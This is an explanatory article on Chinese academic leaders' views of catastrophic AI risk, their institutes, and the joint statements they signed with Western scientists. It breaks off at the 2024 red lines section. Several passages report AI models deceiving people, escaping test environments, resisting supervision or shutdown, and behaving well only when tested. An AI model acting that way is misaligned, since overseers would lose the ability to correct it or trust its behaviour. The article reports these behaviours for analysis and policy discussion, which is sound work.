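# Chinese Academic Leaders on Catastrophic AI Risk and the Role of University Institutes

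## The scientists, the institutes and the terms

Several of China's most senior computer scientists have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could one day cause society-wide harm. Nearly all are professors. They run institutes at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two leading universities, or run state-funded laboratories, and some also advise the government or have founded companies. They worry that people could lose control of AI systems, and that small groups could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons of a kind that only states could manage before. Equally senior colleagues acknowledge these dangers but expect regulation and engineering to contain them.

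### Basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. A cyberattack that shut a large country's hospitals for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

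Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. Loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese) is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever they intended. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, separates misuse (*lanyong*) from accidents (*wuyong*). He recommends law and public scrutiny to counter misuse, and rigorous testing and supervision from research through to use to prevent accidents. Karson Elmgren describes this distinction in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of what Zhang Bo and two other Chinese scientists have said over the years.

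A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Once it is released, its developer can no longer block a dangerous user or withdraw the model, which the developer of a closed model can still do.

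The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in London in April 2026 that discusses misuse, loss of control, frontier models, agents and open-weight models. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories treat misuse, which agents make faster and larger, as the near danger and loss of control as a more distant one.

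### The scientists

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (Yao Qizhi) won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the theory of computation. He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists him as dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and of the newer College of AI. According to TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024), he has also set up four AI institutes across China since 2018. His influence comes largely through his students, who include the founders of the software company Megvii and the driverless-car company Pony.ai.

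Zhang Ya-Qin came to Tsinghua from industry. According to the World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2014, where he headed its research laboratory in Asia and chaired its Chinese business, and was then president of the internet company Baidu until 2019. In 2020 he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Older biographies still describe him as its dean, but Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team* now lists him as founding dean and Yang Liu, a specialist in language processing, as dean.

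Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, is a public policy scholar. He is dean of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and of Schwarzman College, and chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. His biography in HKU's *The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* also lists him as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet.

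Zhang Bo, who belongs to an older generation, helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois for that purpose. Elmgren lists him as dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems.

Huang Tiejun is a professor of computer science at Peking University and has worked on machine vision for more than thirty years. He also chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). He held both positions in July 2026, when Peking University (2026) published one of his talks. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and spoke to the United Nations Security Council about AI in 2023. He is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident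 point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance*, published in July 2026.

Zhou Bowen is the director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory. He spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI work at JD.com, a large online retailer. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, works on computer vision and on systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

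### Universities, laboratories and ministries

A university institute is a research or policy centre inside a university. Some, like IIIS and AIR, do computer science, while others, like I-AIIG, study governance and take part in diplomacy. Both kinds train students and publish papers, but they have no power to make rules.

State-backed laboratories are government-funded research bodies outside the universities, though professors often lead them. BAAI, a nonprofit founded in 2018, was among the first organisations in China to build large language models. Elmgren describes BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory as the anchors of AI research in their cities. A few university institutes and state-backed laboratories belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that represents China in dealings with AI safety institutes abroad.

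Unlike professors, ministries and regulators can impose binding rules on companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates what appears online and much of what AI developers may release. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the national database of software flaws. Neither has settled authority over AI safety as a whole. On the Sinica Podcast (2026), the technology analysts Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo treated it as an open question whether that authority belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, to the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, or to a new body.

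Many professors hold posts in several of these kinds of organization at once. Zhou is a chair professor at Tsinghua, a laboratory director and the founder of a company, Frontis.ai, according to TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*. AIR's list of researchers includes HongJiang Zhang, a former chairman of BAAI, alongside people who have worked for Microsoft, ByteDance and JD.

One reason is a shortage of senior people. When Tsinghua opened its College of AI in April 2024, the college started from nothing and appointed specialists from elsewhere in the university as adjunct professors, Yao (2025) recalled in *Message From Dean*. In August 2026 he told new graduate students that the college had hired 26 young full-time professors, 14 of whom had arrived, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI 천재들의 사령탑이 신입생에게 내린 세 가지 덕목* (2026).

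Each institution also seems to need what the others have. The universities have the students, while the laboratories can gather far more engineers and computing power than a department can. Ministries have authority and want specialist advice, so they appoint professors to expert committees. Companies supply money and a route to market. Tsinghua AIR's *About AIR* describes university and enterprise as twin engines of the institute's work, and The Wire China's *Tsinghua’s Central Role in China’s AI Revolution* (2026) identifies Tsinghua as the institution behind the model developer Zhipu AI and many other start-ups.

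A title alone rarely shows in what capacity someone is speaking. Xue may give his opinion as a scholar one day and chair a government committee the next. His committee post gets him a hearing in Beijing, but it does not make his lectures official policy. Likewise, a laboratory director's statements are not official policy just because the state funds the laboratory.

### *Anquan* and "loss of control"

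The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" (the absence of accidents) and "security" (protection from enemies), so a translator into English has to choose. In the Chinese text of the London statement, *shengwu anquan* corresponds to "biosafety" in a passage about grades of laboratory containment and to "biosecurity" in a passage about defence against attack. Context makes the meaning clear in both places.

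Official usage is harder to classify. At a press conference in September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, described five security challenges from AI. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, four were faults inherent in the technology, problems in controlling frontier models, risks from agents, and misuse. The fifth was "technological hegemony", which included foreign export controls. A Western safety researcher would probably consider that a trade policy issue, but the term *anquan* is broad enough to include it.

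Sacks and Triolo raised a similar difficulty with *kekong*, "controllable", which has long appeared in Chinese technology policy as half of the phrase *anquan kekong*. In rules on hardware and software, the phrase has often concerned dependence on foreign suppliers, so a call for "controllable" AI need not refer to runaway machines. They also observed that discussion among Chinese safety specialists had shifted from bias and deepfakes to loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

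*Shikong* has no established Chinese definition in AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Chinese authors generally understand it as the opposite of control, so any situation that falls short of a given definition of control counts as loss of control.

This still leaves the meaning of "control" unclear. People lose control fairly often if it means that a system does only what its operators have authorised, but they have hardly lost it yet if it means that somebody can still switch the system off.

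Chinese speakers use the term across that range. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with rudimentary intelligence, meaning neural networks that their makers could not reliably control. Wang applied the term to frontier models that broke out of sealed test environments during safety tests and reached real systems outside. That is a serious containment failure, but it does not necessarily mean that nobody could stop the models. Premier Li Qiang used the term even more loosely at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026. AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) quotes him warning of "losing control of technology" alongside ethical lapses. Readers therefore cannot assume that a Chinese warning about *shikong* concerns a superintelligence unless the speaker makes that clear.

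The word "consciousness" also needs careful reading. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and Huang includes self-awareness in his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most Western researchers define by ability alone. Elmgren thinks Zhang probably means that a system would have stable long-term goals, understand its own situation and be able to plan strategically, which together would make it an independent actor. That reading makes sense of Zhang's remark but does not fit every text. Elmgren found that a 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues uses the word in one place for something like the human ability to learn from few examples, and elsewhere for whatever lets a system evade its overseers.

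### How far public statements show private belief

Chinese scholars speak under political constraint. According to Elmgren, politically astute people keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and prominent people occasionally repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they agree with it. Within those limits, scholars have considerable leeway to comment on their own fields where the leadership has not yet taken a position, and their comments there give some indication of what they think.

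Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected China was not having a conversation about AI's risks like the one in the United States. Another suspicion is that Chinese experts talk about safety to make foreigners complacent while Chinese laboratories continue to advance the technology.

Elmgren answers both by looking at the audience. Most of the statements he collected are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences at events in China, and nobody promoted them in English. An attempt to deceive foreigners this way would be remarkably incompetent, and would mainly have affected opinion in China.

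Huang's 2026 talk fits the pattern. He gave it in Chinese, at a forum for Peking University's humanities and social science faculty. He told them that nobody can foresee which abilities a large model will suddenly acquire, or whether those abilities will be good or bad. He also said that he favours building machines more intelligent than people, which someone trying to please Western safety researchers would be unlikely to say.

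The argument works well against the charge of deceiving foreigners, but it is weaker support for sincerity, since a speaker can also have motives at home. Elmgren finds it plausible that some experts take up AI safety to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technologists, and more plausible where their engagement is recent and limited. He also notes that Zhang Bo has some incentive to stress safety problems because of his company. The argument also rests on only three men, Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have made some of their best-known warnings in English and jointly with Western scientists, for an intentionally part-foreign audience, although AIR published the full London statement in Chinese on its website.

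A professor's older statements about losing control of AI are better evidence of his views than recent ones, because the premier himself now speaks of the danger and a professor who does the same runs little political risk. Huang was already writing in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might surpass the human one, and admitted that he did not know whether people would meet angels or devils.

Yao's standing with the leadership makes his position unusual. Ling reported in *President Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship after return* that President Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in 2024, twenty years after Yao's return, to praise him for turning love of country into service. This favour gives Yao more to lose than a junior colleague has, but it probably also gives him more freedom to raise an awkward subject.

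Scientists' spending is another check on what they say about risk. Zhou complains that safety research lags behind work on capabilities, and his laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, yet Elmgren sees no matching effort at BAAI, which has not produced much safety research. Huang doubted at the time that equal investment was realistic. Elmgren guesses that Huang may simply think a very good outcome is more likely than a very bad one.

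## The warning that humans may lose control of AI

The scientists who warn about loss of control mostly rely on the same four-step argument, although none of them sets it out in full. First, AI systems become more autonomous, so people set a goal and leave the planning and work to the machine. Second, a system pursues something nobody intended, because its makers described the goal badly or training gave it a different one. Third, the system has the means to act, such as passwords, money, machinery or the ability to write and run programs. Fourth, people fail to correct it, because they do not notice the problem in time or cannot get the system to comply.

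In a loss of control, unlike in an accident, people can no longer correct the system. A faulty system that runs a power grid could cause a catastrophe, but operators who can still shut it down can limit the damage.

An AI system can resist correction without malice. An agent told to keep a set of servers running cannot do so once someone switches the agent off, so avoiding shutdown helps it succeed. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, told a forum in Shanghai in July 2024 that developers should detect early when agents derive dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, from the goals people give them. Concordia AI (2024), the Beijing organisation that hosted the forum, reported her remarks.

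According to Logogram, Zhang Bo has often said that intelligence and control conflict, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative and so cannot obey people completely. If he is right, engineers can ease the problem but never remove it. His claim is open to question, though, since a good employee also has initiative and still takes instructions.

### Huang Tiejun and the 2021 paper

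Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Slightly earlier, in a 2015 article on the "superbrain", Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain, whether engineers copy the brain physically or simulate it. He reasoned that machines have better components than people and can learn from ever more data, run without rest and cooperate in any number. He also expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

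These are reasons to expect very capable machines, but not to expect that their goals will be wrong. Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people, and he even imagined humanity merging into its evolution.

He addressed the danger itself in 2021, when he and six co-authors, including Gao Wen, wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* for other researchers. The paper names three sources of risk. The first is that models cannot be interpreted, so nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it did what it did. The second is that algorithms and hardware are unreliable. The third is what the paper calls the "uncontrollability of consciousness".

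Elmgren, in Logogram, finds that this list roughly matches one Western researchers were already using: assurance (being able to check what a system is doing), robustness (coping with unexpected conditions) and specification (giving a system the goals people really want). The match seems loosest for consciousness, since a system can have badly specified goals without being conscious.

The authors propose to manage the risks by understanding AI systems better, aligning and controlling them, and setting common standards for architecture, training, data and security. Aligning a system means making its goals match what people intend. The authors' summary of alignment methods draws on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

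Elmgren calls the paper meandering and often unclear. In one section the authors recommend building artificial general intelligence on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. They expect this to make models easier to interpret and to produce human-like consciousness. On one charitable reading, Elmgren suggests, they mean that a single shared learning mechanism would be easier to understand than a separate one for each skill. But researchers are very far from understanding any significant mechanism in a deep network, and a general learning mechanism could well be more abstract and therefore harder to interpret.

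The passage on human values is even weaker. The paper first calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the most successful, a feasible way to give a machine human values. It seems to propose using reinforcement learning to judge the rules, but it is unclear where the feedback would come from. In the next paragraph, the paper calls the same approach extremely difficult and concludes that only a simulation of a whole human brain would work. This looks to Elmgren like a string of related thoughts rather than a serious research proposal.

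Most of these objections concern the remedies and leave the list of dangers largely intact, except for consciousness. The paper uses that word in two senses, so it is unclear how developers would get the humanlike kind without the uncontrollable kind. Unintended goals and failed correction both depend on consciousness. The paper therefore identifies loss of control early but gives little reason to think it likely.

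Huang's later remarks depend less on consciousness. He finds AI frightening because it learns nearly everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. In 2023 he pointed out that language models already had more general knowledge than any individual. He also distinguishes sudden dangers like the first atomic bomb, which alert everyone at once, from gradual ones like pollution from chemical fertiliser, which are hard to measure. In 2024 he forecast that within twenty years AI would be able to do anything people can, but far faster.

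In a mid-2025 interview, someone asked Huang whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety. The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the characters for spear and shield, and Huang replied that the answer to a spear that is too sharp is to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. Elmgren sees some tension between this reply and Huang's signing of the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, since a pause would at least interrupt work on capability.

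The image fits misuse better than loss of control. Defenders can use their own AI against a criminal who attacks with AI. But if nobody can reliably direct such systems, a defence built from them has the same weakness.

### Zeng Yi on extinction

Zeng makes the most direct case that AI could end humanity. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He argued that people should not trust present systems as responsible agents, because they process information without real understanding. His long-term worry was superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect. He said that nobody has given such a system a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one may take decades.

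MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this speech and several of his later statements. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion.

Two months before the speech, Zeng told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks (Shen, 2023). Companies were rushing to build large models, he said, but few of them discussed prevention. He considered the threat as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

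In an interview in March 2024, he said that a superintelligence might be so far above humans that it would regard them as humans regard ants. He added that many people expect it to compete with humanity for resources. The comparison shows how indifference alone could be dangerous, because builders destroy ants' nests without hating ants. But the analogy has an important limit, because people design AI and decide how to train it, while ants had no such influence over people.

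Zeng made his fullest argument in an interview with the Communist Party's main newspaper, published in February (People's Daily, 2026). China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) has excerpts in English. If a superintelligence's goals differ even slightly from human values, he argued, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal does little harm and leaves people time to fix it, while a very strong one pursues the same goal much further.

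Zeng also thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of correction, will probably fail for superintelligence. In this method, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. He did not explain why in the interview, but he also said that humans would be unable to understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts and actions, and people cannot usefully judge what they do not understand. Privacy leaks and disinformation worried him less, because developers can handle them by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again.

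Zeng's conclusion rests partly on his definitions. He describes artificial general intelligence as a tool and superintelligence as a lifelike entity with its own consciousness. Accepting that description means already accepting much of the claim that people could not control superintelligence. His doubt about human feedback does not depend on the description and is the stronger part of his case.

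Zeng would prefer superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism rather than follow rules imposed by people. This would help if its morality turned out well, but a system with bad morals might resist correction because it was acting on its own convictions. Zeng hopes for a "super-altruistic" machine but also asks what happens if it is "super-malevolent". He concludes that it is better to slow down a little and make the foundations safe.

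### Andrew Yao on deception

On 18 July 2026 Yao opened a closed-door evening session at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. He told the more than 70 attendees, including foreign delegates and embassy science officials, that frontier AI carries three main kinds of risk: misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists these risks without defining them.

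Misuse presumably has its usual meaning. AI researchers generally use "long-horizon" for tasks that take an agent many steps, and Yao probably meant loss of control during such tasks. Small errors can build up over a long task, and people see the result long after the decisions that led to it. He may instead have meant a danger in the distant future. Cognitive erosion most likely means that people's judgement weakens as they leave more of their thinking to machines. This would also make AI systems harder to correct, since people who no longer check a system's reasoning are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

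Yao's earlier statements put more weight on people. LongPort reported that, in a conversation with Stuart Russell of Berkeley after the release of GPT-4, Yao said machines might try to change human behaviour. He then corrected himself and warned of misuse, saying that the machines' owners might want to do this and could hide their intention behind complex programs. *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024) reports that he made the claim in its title at WAIC in July 2024. He also suggested there that world output could grow tenfold if AI made everyone ten times more efficient.

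Weeks later he made his starkest statement on record. The Economist reported that he considered AI a greater existential threat to humans than nuclear or biological weapons, and the Turkish newspaper Takvim repeated the remark in *Nükleerden bile tehlikeli! Henry Kissinger’ın Çinlilerle yaptığı ziyaretin perde arkasındaki konu*. The Takvim article gives none of his reasons, so the remark is evidence of little more than how worried he is.

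By June 2025 he was warning about AI systems themselves. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, as quoted by MIRI from the South China Morning Post, and he called for attention to existential risks. In July he gave a reason from his own field, telling the business news service Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

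A guarantee in this sense is a proof. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, and can calculate the most steps it will need. Nobody can prove anything comparable about the behaviour of a large language model, so its developers depend on tests, which cover only the situations they thought to try. Deception makes these tests less reliable, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass and still be dangerous.

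The missing guarantee supports the warning better than the comparison with nuclear weapons does, because it is a fact about present technology. But it shows only that developers cannot rule out failure. Society accepts aircraft and medicines without mathematical proof that they are safe, because long experience and careful testing stand in for proof. Whether testing can do the same for AI depends on how well models can deceive their testers. In the Yicai interview, Yao was cautious about whether people could control systems more intelligent than themselves. He cited several other experts' arguments and added that people everywhere could have better lives if governments and developers handled safety well.

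### Zhang Ya-Qin on agents in the physical world

Of the five, Zhang Ya-Qin says the most about AI's means to act. He divides AI into digital, physical and biological intelligence. Most present uses are digital. Physical AI will run robots, drones, self-driving cars and infrastructure, while biological AI includes brain-computer interfaces and drug development. According to Ge (2026), in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*, Zhang estimated in June 2026 that physical AI was about five years from a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT, and said that robots might eventually outnumber people. Biological AI would take longer.

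As AI spreads into these areas, its mistakes can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it. In the same interview, Zhang named technical malfunction as the first of three kinds of risk, alongside misuse and social disruption. He said an uncontrolled failure could be catastrophic if groups of agents or robots gain access to financial networks, nuclear power stations or large power grids.

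This version of the warning depends on weaker assumptions than Zeng's. A fault in the wrong place is enough, even if the system is not superintelligent and has no goal of its own. Such a failure is also closer to an accident than to loss of control, and ordinary safety engineering already includes ways to reduce the risk, such as limiting what a machine can reach and keeping a manual override.

Zhang had gone further in *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025), an editorial for a Chinese science journal. He wrote that models increasingly deceive people, escape their constraints and resist human supervision, most noticeably when developers release new versions. He also warned that as agents spread, their behaviour will become hard to predict and may set off chain reactions. He expected the potential harm to grow exponentially, and fastest where people use powerful AI in scientific research or to control critical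 infrastructure. He put the risk that someone misuses AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes at medium, up from low.

His figures mostly concern autonomy. He writes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months, and that agents' overall ability and need for computing power grow tenfold each year. He cites no test or incident for deception or resistance to supervision, and he does not explain whose scale the medium rating for weapons risk comes from.

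The editorial's title means "Seize the great opportunity of artificial intelligence", and only one of its five parts deals with risk. That balance is typical of Zhang. *大模型及其发展趋势*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, describes models that plan tasks, write code, use tools and help produce their own next version as a technology trend, under the heading of autonomous intelligence. A safety researcher would recognise these abilities as most of what a system needs to get out of control.

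At the Shanghai forum in July 2024, where Zhang named loss of control and existential risk among his concerns, he proposed that a tenth of AI research and development should go to safety. He also wanted stricter rules for riskier systems, ways to identify AI-generated content, better international communication and clear red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours forbidden to all AI systems. In March 2026 he told the Boao Forum, a conference of political and business leaders on the island of Hainan, that every agent must have a clearly responsible party behind it, according to GMT8 Press' *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026). Making someone responsible for an agent would not stop it once it was beyond control, but it would give that party good reason to limit the agent's access and keep the ability to switch it off.

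### Zheng Nanning on self-improvement

Zheng's warning was brief, but he had unusual access to the leadership. In April 2025 he briefed the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, on AI. In July he gave a keynote speech at WAIC's main forum in Shanghai, to an audience from government, business and academia, with one slide on safety and governance. He had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

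He discussed a change from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" AI, by which he meant systems that understand a goal, make plans, grasp cause and effect and work with other agents. He argued that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself, that it will develop faster once it takes charge of its own training, and that it could then go beyond what people can predict or control.

Evaluators need weeks or months to study a new model. If AI systems produce the next one sooner, evaluators will always be studying a model that developers have already replaced, and any fault they miss may pass to its successors. Huang had mentioned recursive self-improvement in 2015, and at the 2024 forum Zeng spoke about AI systems that evolve by themselves, so the idea was not new in China, but Zheng's standing made his warning notable. This does not mean he gave the Politburo the same warning in April.

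He also pointed to competition, saying that a company or country that deploys AI quickly may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken explainability and human oversight. People could then lose control without any machine resisting them, because each competitor gave up a little supervision for speed. This could happen even if AI is neither conscious nor deceptive, and the same mechanism is familiar from other industries where safety checks take time.

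Chinese authorities have since used similar language. An official AI safety framework from 2026 includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). In July 2026, President Xi spoke publicly of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. However, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that China's leaders are clearly worried about alignment as safety researchers use the term.

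### Evidence from incidents and tests

The speeches describe few experiments, but events in 2026 support some of their claims. Thorbecke describes agents that escaped from test environments and breached other systems, the same kind of failure that Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration raised in September. If the testers meant to contain the agents, the agents did something unintended and found the means to do it. The incidents are weaker evidence that humans could not correct the agents, since people may still have been able to shut them down after they escaped.

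In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, according to the headlines of its *AI Safety in China*, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Yao and Xue had already signed a joint statement with Western scientists in July 2025 that some systems showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control. Shanghai AI Laboratory now tests models for deception and self-replication, among other behaviours.

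All this makes Yao's prediction about deception and Zhang's claim that models escape constraints more credible than when they made them. Predicting a permanent loss of control from this evidence is still an extrapolation. It assumes that the behaviour will persist in stronger models and that methods of correction will not improve fast enough. Zeng's doubts about human feedback and Zheng's worry about pace are reasons to take the second assumption seriously, but neither man has measured how quickly methods of correction are falling behind.

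People who accept the danger can also disagree about which restrictions it justifies. Gao Wen, Huang's co-author in 2021, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears should not hold back AI development. According to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design parameters or change their own goals. Huang, Yao and Zeng worry about the same systems. Such systems are difficult to identify in time, and if Yao is right about deception, one may look harmless until it acts.

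### The Capitol Hill meeting

In the spring of 2026, Zeng and Xue gave the warning at a public meeting on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired the meeting, which was about existential risk from AI and international cooperation. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, dates the meeting to 30 April. The online recording is dated 29 April, perhaps because of the time difference with Beijing.

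According to Tsinghua, the four agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome if nobody acts, rather than distant science fiction. They also agreed that current assessments may underestimate the risk and that governments are doing too little. They thought AI governance should stand above geopolitical rivalry, and compared it with nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

Zeng told the meeting that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical method for doing so. His argument puts the burden of proof on developers, and he did not claim to have shown that superintelligence would escape control. People who think developers should be free to proceed until a specific danger appears will not find this sufficient, and much of the disagreement over loss of control is about which side has to prove its case.

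Xue spoke mainly about institutions. He said that regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, and proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety. MIRI lists him with Yao and Zeng among those who have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but quotes only his remark about fragmented agreements. His presence shows that he takes the danger seriously enough to discuss it in public with American critics of the industry, but it is weaker evidence that he shares Zeng's view of extinction.

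The agreement between the speakers is also weak evidence of scholarly opinion in either country, since Sanders brought them together to discuss existential risk. But the two Chinese speakers hold senior posts at home, and they made their case in the legislature of China's main rival. Sanders closed by saying that citizens of both countries expect their governments to work together against potentially catastrophic risks.

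## Joint statements with Western scientists on cyberattacks, biological weapons and red lines

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue and Huang have all signed joint warnings with Western scientists through the IDAIS meetings, whose participants have issued five statements since 2023. All five statements mention loss of control, but they also discuss misuse, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, in more depth than most of the scientists' own speeches. The latest statement, from London in April 2026, includes a one-year forecast about cyberattacks.

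### How the dialogues work

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023 together with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who, like Yao, has won the Turing Award. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and hoped to inform the talks between governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. (Noema places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, but that was the site of the government summit.)

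The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A local institution usually co-hosts each meeting. In China, the co-hosts have been institutions that the scientists themselves lead. BAAI, which Huang chairs, co-hosted the Beijing meeting, while Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhou is director, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, co-hosted the Shanghai one. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting.

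Participants in the Beijing meeting spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement at the end of it. On the second day they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the model developer 01.AI. The press release *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it does not name them or report any promises. The Venice and Shanghai meetings followed much the same pattern.

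The organisers list Zhou among the prominent participants in Shanghai, but he is not among the signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, who include two researchers from his laboratory. He may have had any number of reasons for not signing.

Most people at these meetings already take the danger seriously, so their agreement is poor evidence of how common their view is among scientists in their countries. The statements are more useful as a record of the exact wording that senior scientists from both China and the West were willing to sign.

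### Oxford, October 2023

The first statement is short and broad. Its 19 signatories, four of them based in China, thought that frontier models might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that users could easily get round the safety filters of the time. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, also includes the Chinese version, which uses *jiang* ("will") where the English uses "may".

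The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also asked for "clear red lines", which they did not yet specify. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately.

Their other main request was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin signed statements with that figure in Oxford and, five months later, in Beijing. Speaking for himself in Shanghai in July 2024, he proposed a tenth. Perhaps he thought a tenth was more achievable, but signing a joint statement clearly does not mean that someone would defend every number in it.

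### The red lines of March 2024

The Beijing participants listed five red lines and said the list was not exhaustive. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the full wording.

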